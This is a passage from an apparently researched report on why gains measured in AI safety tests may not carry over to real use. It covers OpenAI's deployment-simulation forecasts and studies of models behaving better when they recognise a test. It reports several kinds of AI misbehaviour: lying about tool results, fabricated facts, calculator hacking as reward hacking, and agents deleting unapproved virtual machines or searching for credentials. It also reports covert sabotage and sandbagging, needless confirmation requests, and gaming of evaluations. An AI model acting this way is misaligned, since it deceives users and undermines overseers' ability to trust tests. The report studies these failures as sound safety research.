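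Newer methods solve part of this problem. In *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, Imbens and Xu (2025) re-analysed a widely used subset of the men's data after dropping people who had no close counterpart in the other group. With one survey, a range of methods gave similar estimates centred on the trial's result. With the other, the methods roughly agreed but showed a loss where the trial showed a small gain. The samples were so small that chance could explain that difference.

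Imbens and Xu also ran a placebo test by looking for an effect on earnings in 1975, which the training could not have changed because it had not yet begun. With both surveys, every method found a large negative "effect". The groups probably still differed in ways the adjustments had missed, so the close match with the first survey may have been partly luck. Imbens and Xu warn that this match may have given researchers "a false sense of confidence".

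LaLonde's problem arises when a developer compares people who chose the new release with people who stayed with the old one. An offline test avoids it because both releases can answer the same prompts. For the comparison between users, a developer could borrow the placebo test and compare the two groups in the weeks before the release, when all of them were using the old model. The update cannot have caused any difference found then.

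### Copying the trial's design

Medical records can come much closer to a trial's result if they contain the right information. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports on RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that tried to reproduce the results of 32 drug trials using American insurance claims. The researchers registered a plan for each trial before analysing the outcomes and applied the trial's entry rules as far as they could. They then matched patients who started the drug with similar patients who started an alternative, aiming to balance the two groups on more than 100 characteristics.

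The matching made a large difference. A diabetes drug cut the rate of serious cardiovascular events by 13% in the LEADER trial. The estimate from insurance claims was a 43% cut before matching and an 18% cut after.

Wang and Schneeweiss measured agreement in several ways. One was the correlation between the paired results, which would be 1 if they lined up perfectly and 0 if they were unrelated:

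| | All 32 trials | 16 trials copied closely | 16 trials copied less closely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Estimate from claims within the trial's margin of error | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Full or partial agreement on statistical significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |

These figures probably overstate how reliable insurance claims data are in general, because the team picked trials that it expected to be able to copy. It also devised the split between close and less close copies after running the studies. Removing one or two unusual pairs could change the overall correlation to as little as 0.44 or as much as 0.86. But two of the trials had not reported their results when the team analysed the claims, so it could not have steered those analyses towards a known answer, and both trials later agreed with its estimates.

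The same pattern appears in a broader and less selective set of studies. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, reviewed 106 such pairs, including most of those from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 pairs in which the emulation copied the trial most closely. Selective publication may have raised these correlations too, since only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol or registration.

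Some of the failures have obvious explanations. Two studies in the review used records in which 98.8% of the patients were men, compared with 66% in the trial, and both gave results clearly different from the trial's. In *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, Heyard and colleagues re-analysed 29 of the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs and traced much of the disagreement to treatments that began in hospital, which insurance claims do not record, to drugs that took a long time to work, and to trials that made patients stop their existing treatment. But in the larger review, the design features that remained in the final model explained only about 10% of the variation in agreement.

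Stopping patients' existing treatment can make a new one look better than it is. In IMPACT, a trial of inhalers for chronic lung disease, the new treatment reduced the rate of flare-ups by 15%, while insurance claims showed a 13% increase. Patients had to give up their usual medication to join the trial, so part of the apparent benefit may reflect harm to those who lost a treatment that was helping them. Confounding in the claims may also have contributed to the gap between the two results. Presenters at Duke University's *FDA Webinar on the RCT DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026) called this kind of study a "take-away-what-works" trial and gave an example in which 38% of patients had previously been on triple therapy.

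Offline safety tests can also leave out safeguards that already work. OpenAI ran its workplace tests without the default confirmation policy, which made GPT-6 Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol look larger.

### Weaker delivery

Patients in ordinary care often stop taking a drug sooner than patients in a trial, whose organisers work hard to keep them on it. Wang and Schneeweiss found this when they compared insurance claims with three trials of treatments whose benefits took time to appear. Patients were typically followed on treatment for 24 to 36 months in the trials, but only 4 to 18 months in the claims. In HORIZON, a trial of an osteoporosis drug, the drug cut fractures by 41%, compared with 28% in the claims. Shorter treatment could explain the smaller benefit, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

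Government nudges lost strength at an earlier stage. DellaVigna and Linos asked the people who ran the trials to rate, from 1 to 5, how close the final version was to the one they had wanted. Academic researchers mostly answered 4 or 5, while the government units typically answered 3. Officials often had to use letters and emails, and could rarely change what happens when a person does nothing, although changing that default tends to have a larger effect.

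Everyone whose messages go to a given model release gets the same trained model, whereas patients can stop taking their tablets. The developer can check its logs to see which model replied. The system around the model may still vary, but a developer can record that variation far more easily than a doctor can record missed doses.

AI developers may make compromises like those the government units made. A safety technique that works well in a research paper may reach the product in a milder form, perhaps because the full version slows the model down or makes it refuse too many harmless requests. The gain would then be smaller for every user. Testing the finished release would reveal this reduction, which the figure from the research paper would not reflect.

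### Why there is no standard discount

These studies don't support a simple rule for discounting reported gains, such as halving every one. The average nudge was 84% weaker in the government trials when measured in percentage points, and 76% weaker when measured as a percentage increase. Those figures compare two collections of different nudges, so they don't show how much any one nudge weakened when a government adopted it. They also reflect the publishing habits of one academic field.

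In medicine, there was hardly any average shrinkage to correct for. The mean difference between the paired results in RCT-DUPLICATE was close to zero. In the review by Wang, Tang and colleagues, relative effects such as risk ratios were on average 0.97 times those in the trials, a difference within the margin of error. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, which combined 29 earlier reviews, found a median ratio of 0.92 but classed 43.2% of the differences as "extreme".

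RCT-DUPLICATE and similar projects choose patients who resemble those in the trial. So they can show whether analyzing patient records gives the same result as a trial, but not how much a drug's benefit would shrink among patients the trial would have excluded.

Even among similar patients, an average difference near zero is a poor guide to any single result. For a drug that cut an outcome by 40% in its trial, the range that covered about 95% of the pairs in RCT-DUPLICATE would correspond to a cut of between 12% and 59% in the insurance claims.

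## Forecasts made before release and checked afterwards

No standard adjustment can turn a test result into a prediction about real use, but a developer can forecast how often a particular release will fail with real users, then count the failures after launch. OpenAI was working on such forecasts by December 2025, when Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll published *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations* on its research blog. As the title suggests, they wanted tests that a model would not recognise as tests and that would reveal misalignment (behaviour that goes against what users or developers intend) before a release. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI claimed only that its earlier research could predict whether a failure rate would rise very significantly.

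The same three researchers and eight colleagues then developed the idea into a method called deployment simulation. Their study of its forecasts (Williams et al.) is the most detailed public comparison of predicted and actual failure rates for a series of AI releases, and its results are mixed.

### How deployment simulation works

Suppose a company wants to know how a new model, X, will behave when it replaces the current model, Y. The method has five steps:

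1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest. What remains is called the prefix.
2. Have X write the next response, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. Search the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grader's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. These rates are the forecast.
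5. If the company releases X, run the same graders on its real responses and compare the results.

Williams and colleagues write *r*(X→Y) for the rate of some behaviour when model X responds to prefixes from model Y's conversations, and *r*(X) for the rate once people are using X. For example, *r*(5.4→5.2) is the rate when GPT-5.4 responds to prefixes from conversations people had with GPT-5.2. They forecast that *r*(X) will equal *r*(X→Y).

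Random sampling preserves the mix of contexts. If 1% of real conversations involve distress, about 1% of the prefixes will too, so the developer doesn't have to reweight them. But the mix comes from Y's users. The earlier replies in each prefix are also Y's, so X has to continue a conversation that another model began.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations held between August 2025 and March 2026. Roughly 200,000 each came from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 came from GPT-5.4, all in the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. They tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were harmful or disallowed content, such as hate, sexual content and encouraging users to depend on the model emotionally. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

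The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, labelled only the last response in each conversation. For the nine misalignment categories, it also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before answering. It needed the chain of thought to identify "fabricated facts", for example, which the study defines as presenting something as true when the chain of thought indicates otherwise. An accurate forecast therefore means the researchers correctly predicted what this grader would flag.

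### What the forecasts had to beat

Simulating hundreds of thousands of responses is worthwhile only if simpler methods predict less accurately. Williams and colleagues compared it with two such methods. The simpler one assumed that GPT-5.4 would have the same failure rates as GPT-5.2.

The other used the hard prompts from OpenAI's system cards. To predict a direction, the researchers checked whether the new model failed more or less often on these prompts than the old one. Predicting a rate in real use took another step, because failure rates on hard prompts are far higher. For each category they fitted the line

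log *q* = α log *x* + β

where *x* is a model's failure rate on the hard prompts and *q* is its failure rate in real use. They fitted it to GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then used it to convert GPT-5.4's test result. Three models are very few for fitting a line, and the hard prompts covered only nine of the 20 behaviours.

The researchers preregistered three hypotheses for GPT-5.4, meaning that they publicly recorded them, along with the planned analysis, before seeing the results:

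- **H1:** simulation predicts failure rates better than assuming no change.
- **H2:** simulation predicts them better than the hard prompts do.
- **H3:** no new kind of misaligned behaviour appears in ChatGPT at a rate of about 3 in 100,000 or more.

The team registered its first predictions for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the release. After the release, it made its simulation more realistic, and on April 20 it registered new predictions, which became the main ones. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes, which were drawn from real conversations in the second and third weeks after launch, until April 21. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the study, calls the GPT-5.4 predictions pre-registered and does not mention the revision. The predictions for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

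### Predicting the direction of change

A developer deciding whether to release a model may mainly want to know which failures will become more common. Across the three model changes from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the rate of some type of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, and the hard prompts did so in 7. With smaller changes in rate included, simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

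Three of the hard prompts' six misses involved extremism. No model in the series had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, while the real rate went up, down and up again. Without extremism, simulation would have got 9 of the 10 large changes right and the hard prompts 7, making simulation's lead much smaller. Only four of the 13 cases came from GPT-5.4. Simulation got all four right and the hard prompts got two.

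The change from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 shows how these predictions bear on reported gains. These are the percentage changes in failure rates, calculated from the rates in the study:

| | Hard prompts | Simulation | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | −87% | −27% | −53% |
| Harassment | −35% | −15% | −20% |
| Sexual content involving minors | −90% | −21% | −23% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | −53% | −27% | −44% |
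| Self-harm | −35% | −82% | −9% |
| Extremism | no failures | −32% | −60% |
| Violence | −37% | −44% | +1% |
| Violent wrongdoing | −49% | −58% | +26% |
| Sexual content | −41% | −33% | +67% |

GPT-5.2 improved on the hard prompts in eight of the nine categories. In real use, five of those eight improved by less than they had on the hard prompts, one hardly changed, and two got worse. Simulation did little better for this release. It came closer than the hard prompts to the real change in five of the nine categories, but it predicted improvement in all nine, including the two that got worse. Some of the real changes may also reflect changes in what people were asking.

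### Predicting the rate

Simulation can also forecast the failure rate itself, without a fitted line. The researchers compared predicted and actual rates for all 20 behaviours in GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, giving 60 pairs. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI reported a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

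The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some of these behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and they mostly stay that way from one release to the next. Any method that separates the common ones from the rare ones will therefore score well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

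The two methods made different mistakes, as some of the GPT-5.4 results show. The figures are cases per 100,000 responses:

| | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
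| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools, which means misstating or inventing what a tool returned, more than tripled. Simulation predicted this increase almost exactly, while a developer who assumed no change would have had no warning. But simulation failed to predict the rise in emotional reliance, and its forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. Its forecasts were off by more than a factor of two for five of the 20 behaviours. Reusing the old rates gave errors that large for seven behaviours, but the largest was not much more than a factor of five.

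For the formal tests, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising it made the outcome. If a method predicts a rate *p* and the grader flags *K* of *N* real responses, the score is

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

and lower is better. Multiplying a rate by the wrong factor costs more when the behaviour is common. The forecast for fabricated facts was only 2.5 times too low, but it hurt the simulation's score more than the forecast for calculator hacking did.

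On this measure, simulation did better than assuming no change for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.6567). This result does not support H1. It also does not show that the old rates are the better guide, because a few common behaviours dominate the average. If the average had excluded fabricated facts, simulation would have scored better.

Simulation predicted better than the old rates for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Part of this advantage comes from how the behaviours were grouped, because a method that predicts no change must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 for every behaviour in the first group. A developer also can't know before release which behaviours will change that much. Still, a forecast that repeats the last figure can't warn of new problems, and for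 that purpose a noisy forecast may be more useful than one with a smaller average error.

Simulation scored better than the hard prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.0469). The p-value is the probability that chance would favour simulation at least this strongly if the two methods were equally good. Each category would then be as likely to favour one method as the other, which gives 512 equally likely combinations across the nine categories. In 24 of them, the average is at least as good for simulation as the observed average.

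The result depends on which version of the forecasts is used:

| Version | p for H1 | p for H2 |
|---|---|---|
| March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April, before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting errors | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The team's pre-release forecasts did not clearly beat either alternative, but the April version clearly beat the hard prompts. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes, both of which had made simulation look better. One was in the code for the hard-prompt estimates, and the other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. They corrected both and say that the final result for H2 should not count as confirming the hypothesis, even though its p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

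### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

Calculator hacking is a small deception that first appeared with GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for information. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns behaviour that was rewarded in training but wasn't what its developers wanted. Calculator hacking was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in any release the study covered.

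This behaviour was also the only new kind of misalignment that the researchers knew of in this ChatGPT traffic, so they could test step 3 only once. Their automated audit found the behaviour in a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, and would have done so before release. That is encouraging, but the behaviour was common, which made it easier to find. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new, which is consistent with H3. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

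Finding a behaviour is easier than predicting how common it will be. For GPT-5.4, the forecast rate of calculator hacking was 1.7 per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. In 200,000 responses, those rates would produce 3 or 4 cases and about 70 cases respectively, so sampling error cannot explain the gap.

To find out what went wrong, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 also respond to prefixes from its own conversations. This let them split each error into two parts:

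*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4→5.4)] × [*r*(5.4→5.4) / *r*(5.4)]

The left side is the forecast divided by the real rate. The first ratio on the right compares the same model, in the same simulation, on old and new conversations, so it measures the error from shifts in traffic. The last ratio compares the model in simulation and in real use on conversations from the same release, so it measures the error from the replay environment. That error could come from tools that behave differently or software that passes the model its instructions in another form.

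Suppose the real rate of some behaviour is 40 per 100,000, and the simulation gives 20 on the new model's own conversations and 30 on the old model's. The replay environment halves the rate, but the older conversations provoke the behaviour 1.5 times as often, so the forecast of 30 is only 25% too low. Fixing only the environment would raise the forecast to 60, which is 50% too high.

For GPT-5.4, most of the biggest errors came from the replay environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that their replay ran on different software from the live product, a mismatch they have since fixed. They expect such errors to be easier to fix than those caused by changes in what users ask. The prefixes came from conversations between December 11 and January 31, so even the latest were nearly six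 weeks older than the first conversations used for scoring. More recent prefixes might have worked better, since failure rates can change considerably even while the same release is in use.

A developer can only calculate the full split after release, because the calculation needs conversations with the new model. But it can measure the environment error in advance on the current model, by comparing *r*(Y→Y) with *r*(Y). It can also compare two simulated rates, *r*(X→Y) and *r*(Y→Y), so that bias affecting both models equally cancels out. For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Both simulated rates were far too low, but the predicted change, a fall of 3%, was less far from the actual rise of 13%. The bias cancels less well if the new model reacts differently to the flaws in the replay, just as a test misleads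 when only one of two releases behaves better under test.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

A chatbot's reply depends mostly on the conversation, but a coding agent also reads files, runs commands and contacts other services, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. To replay the task exactly, a developer would have to restore everything the agent could access. Letting an unreleased model run on live systems would be simpler, but it might cause the damage the developer was trying to forecast.

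Williams and colleagues used another language model to stand in for the outside world. Whenever the agent called a tool, this simulator wrote the result. They tried it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, when it was running on GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 took over as the agent and GPT-5.4 acted as the simulator, with four aids:

- the record of the original task, so that the same command could get the same result;
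- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator could run commands;
- a database of tool calls and their results from other tasks;
- read-only access to network services.

The original record also let the simulator reproduce accidents such as a lost connection. This matters for safety forecasts because agents often misbehave when a tool fails unexpectedly. The record is less helpful when the new model takes a very different approach to the task.

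To test how realistic the simulation was, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated version of the same final turn and asked which was real. If the simulation were perfect, the judge would pick the simulated version half the time. It did so 11.6% of the time with none of the four aids and 49.5% with all four. The researchers had improved the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds, so the judge was not easy to fool. But it was built on the same model as the simulator and may have missed some of the simulator's mistakes. The tasks also came only from cases where the full state of the code was available.

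Realistic-looking output doesn't guarantee realistic failure rates, so the researchers had GPT-5.4 redo its own tasks and compared its rate of misbehaviour with the original record. The rates were similar, though OpenAI describes them as only just within the margin of error. This comparison checks the replay environment, not whether the forecast for GPT-5.5 came true.

OpenAI published a forecast in the GPT-5.5 card in April 2026. It had GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 continue the same internal coding tasks, and a monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking, and level 4 covers behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. GPT-5.5 showed slightly more misalignment than GPT-5.4 in several categories, nearly all of it at low severity. The rate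 at level 3 was 0.01% for both models, and nothing reached level 4.

OpenAI then sorted the flagged cases into recurring patterns. GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on what code it could change, or took action when the user had only asked a question. An overall score would not have shown these differences, which give developers specific behaviors to look for after release.

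The forecast can include only what the monitor detects. On 21 real transcripts that staff had rated at level 3, the monitor gave the right level or higher 97.6% of the time, but on 63 borderline ones it did so only 69% of the time. To test how well it would handle unfamiliar misbehaviour, OpenAI removed one category description at a time from the monitor's instructions. The monitor then rated 95% of the level 3 cases at level 2 or above, but fewer than half at level 3. Staff at the time mainly reviewed cases rated 3 or 4, so they could have missed many examples of a new and serious problem even if it had appeared in the simulation.

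### Forecasts in later system cards

The GPT-5.5 card also forecast how the model would behave in ChatGPT. OpenAI warned of significant bias in these estimates because simulating GPT-5.4 with that model's own conversations had not reproduced its real failure rates. The new simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would fabricate more facts than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI thought that removing personal details from the conversations might have caused this result. Users' experience with GPT-5.5 could have shown whether the forecasts were right, but by the next card OpenAI had changed its simulation too much for a fair check. It promised to prioritize such checks in future. As of July 2026, GPT-5.4 was the only release for which OpenAI had scored forecasts that it fixed before seeing the outcomes.

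In the July card for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI applied the study's lessons by comparing two simulated rates, *r*(5.6 Sol→5.5) and *r*(5.5→5.5), to cancel shared bias. It forecast about the same amount of disallowed content overall as with GPT-5.5. Among misaligned behaviours, it forecast 10% fewer cases of concealed uncertainty and about 30% fewer false claims of having completed work. It found no calculator hacking in the simulation.

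OpenAI called a change significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 10% of the time, and it did not adjust for the number of behaviours it tested. With 20 behaviours, that rule could produce up to two false alarms on average even if nothing had changed. The card reports four significant changes, including those in sexual content and mental health, so one or two of them may well be due to chance.

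The card also reports how well the simulation reproduced GPT-5.5's real behaviour. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, and several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance. These figures cover only the replay environment. The error in the forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol would also include the effect of any change in what users asked after the release.

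For coding agents, OpenAI came closer to checking a forecast. Its simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real use inside the company showed increases of similar size. In one case, a user had approved the deletion of three virtual machines. The model could not find them, chose three others without asking, stopped the processes running on them and removed working copies of code. The match between simulation and monitoring is useful evidence that simulation can predict a rise in serious misbehaviour. However, some of the replayed tasks came from staff using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the simulation included the kind of work that people would give the new model. A forecast made before any use would lack that information.

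In September 2026 OpenAI forecast improvements for two GPT-6 models, again on internal coding tasks:

| | Tasks | Level 3 flags, GPT-5.6 Sol | Level 3 flags, new model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54,218 | 73 | 34 | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 50,319 | 66 | 42 | 36% |

The number of serious cases is small, even across more than 50,000 tasks. If we treat the flags as independent counts, the margin of error runs from about 30% to 69% for Astra and from about 6% to 57% for GPT-6 Sol. The totals also don't show that some behaviors got worse. The monitor flagged Astra more often than its predecessor for searching for credentials, and GPT-6 Sol more often for moving data where it should not go.

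The simulation was slightly less convincing than before. A judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol mistook the simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time with Astra. The figure in the GPT-5.5 card was 47.5%, with a judge based on GPT-5.4, though the newer judge may be better at spotting fakes. Both GPT-6 models also showed signs of suspecting a test more often than the models in the original traffic had. Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol remained when OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model's output mentioned a possible test.

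The level 3 rate for GPT-5.6 Sol in these comparisons, about 0.13%, is 13 times the 0.01% reported in the GPT-5.5 card for that model. OpenAI changed its severity levels between the two cards and increased the number of categories it tracked from 6 to 11, so the ratio doesn't measure how much worse the newer model was.

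## Experiments on whether models behave differently when tested

OpenAI had good reason to check whether evaluation awareness explained GPT-6 Astra's lead. If the new model recognises tests more often than the old one, and behaves better when it does, part of the measured improvement may come from better test recognition.

Suppose two releases are equally safe. Each fails 20% of the time when it takes a task for real work and 2% of the time when it recognises a test. If a release recognises a share *a* of the test prompts, its measured failure rate is

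(1 − *a*) × 20% + *a* × 2%

Suppose two releases of a model each fail on 20% of the prompts they don't recognise as tests and 2% of those they do. If the old release recognises 10% of the test prompts and the new one recognises 60%, their measured failure rates are 18.2% and 9.2%. The developer could report that failures had halved, although users whose prompts never look like tests would see a 20% failure rate from both. If both releases recognised 60% of the prompts, each would score 9.2%, and the test would correctly show no gain. Anyone checking a reported gain therefore needs to know how much recognition rose between releases and how much it changes the model's behaviour.

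### Detecting a test, mentioning it and acting on it

A model may be able to tell a test from real use but do so only when asked. It may also recognize a test, write this in its chain of thought, and behave no differently. Williams and colleagues measured several of these things separately for GPT-5.2, using real ChatGPT conversations, simulated ones, and traditional evaluations ranging from mathematics and coding to tests for deception.

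A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read finished transcripts and judged whether each came from an evaluation or from production traffic, as a measure of the ability to detect a test. Other monitors read the chain of thought. One looked for explicit reasoning about being in an alignment test, meaning a test for misaligned behaviour. Another looked for "metagaming", a broader category covering any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the task.

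| | Traditional evaluations | Production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the model classes it as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Chain of thought mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Chain of thought shows metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

On all three measures, the rates for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones. The copy of GPT-5.2 seems to have relied largely on obvious formatting clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from users who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

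The copy identified nearly every test, while GPT-5.2 mentioned a test in at most about a quarter of alignment evaluations. The lack of any mention in the chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't noticed a test. But the copy had the whole transcript and was asked directly, so its near-perfect score doesn't show that GPT-5.2 noticed while it was working. The rate at which GPT-5.2 recognized tests is probably between the two.

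None of these measures shows whether recognising a test changed the model's behaviour. To find that out, researchers have to change what the model believes about its situation and see whether it acts differently.

### Anti-scheming training in o3

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, tried to train models out of covert actions such as lying, sabotage and deliberate underperformance. They trained two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, against one type of covert action, and then measured many types across 26 evaluations:

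| | Covert actions before | Covert actions after | Mentions a test before | Mentions a test after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13.0% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions fell by about 97% in both models, but both also mentioned tests more often. To find out whether this affected their behavior, the researchers edited the models' reasoning partway through a task and let them continue. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks such as "This might be an alignment test" and less common when they inserted them. They concluded that increased awareness of being tested had probably caused part of the reduction.

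The figures in the table give a rough idea of how large that part could be. If every additional run in which o3 mentioned a test would otherwise have ended in a covert action, those runs would account for 2.2 points of the 12.6-point fall, or about a sixth. For o4-mini, the same assumption accounts for 4.6 of 8.4 points, or more than half. Most of o3's gain therefore looks real, unless the model also became much better at recognising tests without mentioning them. The training worked partly on the chain of thought, so it may have changed what the models wrote as well as what they did.

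In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, one of the researchers explained that evaluation awareness rose even though the team had filtered out training examples that showed it. A post on OpenAI's research blog, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), traces some of o3's awareness to a stage before any safety training. During part of its training to solve harder problems, the share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. An update meant only to make a model more capable could therefore change its safety scores.

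A fall in written metagaming can be just as hard to interpret. One test gives a model a strong incentive to falsify a log. Misaligned actions on this test fell from 95.2% to 0.7% between a late stage of capability training and the public release of o3, and written metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing its metagaming down.

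### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Editing a model's written reasoning cannot remove its awareness of being tested if the model never writes that awareness down. Anthropic tried to affect this unwritten awareness by changing the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released in 2025 and called its most aligned model so far. Apollo Research had also tested the model and, according to Fortune (2025), could not rule out that its low deception rates were partly due to evaluation awareness.

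A language model represents ideas as patterns of numbers. Researchers can find a pattern that roughly corresponds to a particular idea and subtract it while the model is running, which weakens the idea's influence. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes experiments with 14 such patterns. Ten were internal features linked to ideas such as fake content, fiction or living in a simulation. Anthropic derived the other four by comparing the model's activity on pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one describing a scenario as fictional and another describing it as real.

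Anthropic suppressed each pattern in turn and ran the model on several tests that tempt it to misbehave:

| Test | Normally mentions a test | Normal rate of misaligned actions | Rate after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% at most |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the invented scenarios, the older Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions about 11% of the time, while the new model's measured rate was zero. With the most damaging pattern suppressed, the new model's rate was 8% or 9%, roughly a fifth to a quarter lower than Sonnet 4's. This is the least favourable reading of the result, because suppressing most of the other patterns gave rates of 1% to 5% or had no effect. It also compares an altered new model with an unaltered old one. Sonnet 4 might have misbehaved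 more often too if Anthropic had suppressed the same patterns in it.

In the research sabotage test, by contrast, Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of scenarios, so nearly all of the gain remained after suppression, even though Sonnet 4.5 had mentioned a test every time. How often a model mentions a test is evidently a poor guide to how much that awareness affects its behavior.

A simpler check would be to ignore the responses in which the model mentions a test and count failures in the rest. On the invented scenarios, that would leave fewer than 20 responses out of 100. Even with no failures in 20 responses, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14%, which is above Sonnet 4's 11%. Developers most need a check when a model recognises most of the tests, but this one is weakest then because so few responses remain.

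Anthropic also repeated the experiment on a version of Sonnet 4.5 from earlier in its training. Suppression raised misbehaviour more in that version than in the finished model, sometimes to above Sonnet 4's rate. Anthropic concluded that later training had probably made the model both more aware of tests and better behaved for other reasons. The awareness need not involve a plan to deceive, since recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles.

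Altering a model this way can cause errors. Anthropic adjusted the strength of the suppression by hand to get a visible effect without making the model incoherent, and discarded garbled responses. As a control, it suppressed ten random features at the same strength and saw no misaligned actions, so disruption alone is unlikely to explain the misaligned actions. But in one altered run the model took a harmful action without reasoning about it first, which is unusual when such models misbehave naturally. Anthropic thought the suppression might have damaged its reasoning. A pattern might also combine the idea of a test with that of acting ethically, so that removing it would make the model behave worse whether or not it had recognised a test. Anthropic considered this less likely because none of its contrasting prompts mentioned good or bad behaviour, but could not rule it out.

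Other evidence suggests that Sonnet 4.5's improvement was partly real. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* points out that the model also improved in parts of the evaluation that could easily have been ordinary use, so it had no way to know that those were tests. Anthropic expected refusals based on suspicion of a test or trick to be rare in deployment, according to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Out of Alignment*. If so, any of the measured gain that came from such refusals would mostly be absent in real use.

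Anthropic withheld the full results of one group of extreme scenarios for its next small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In a passage from the system card quoted by Willison, the company said that the model had often recognised that it was being tested, and that the company did not trust the results to represent real situations of that kind.

### Sandbox tests of Claude Mythos 5.2

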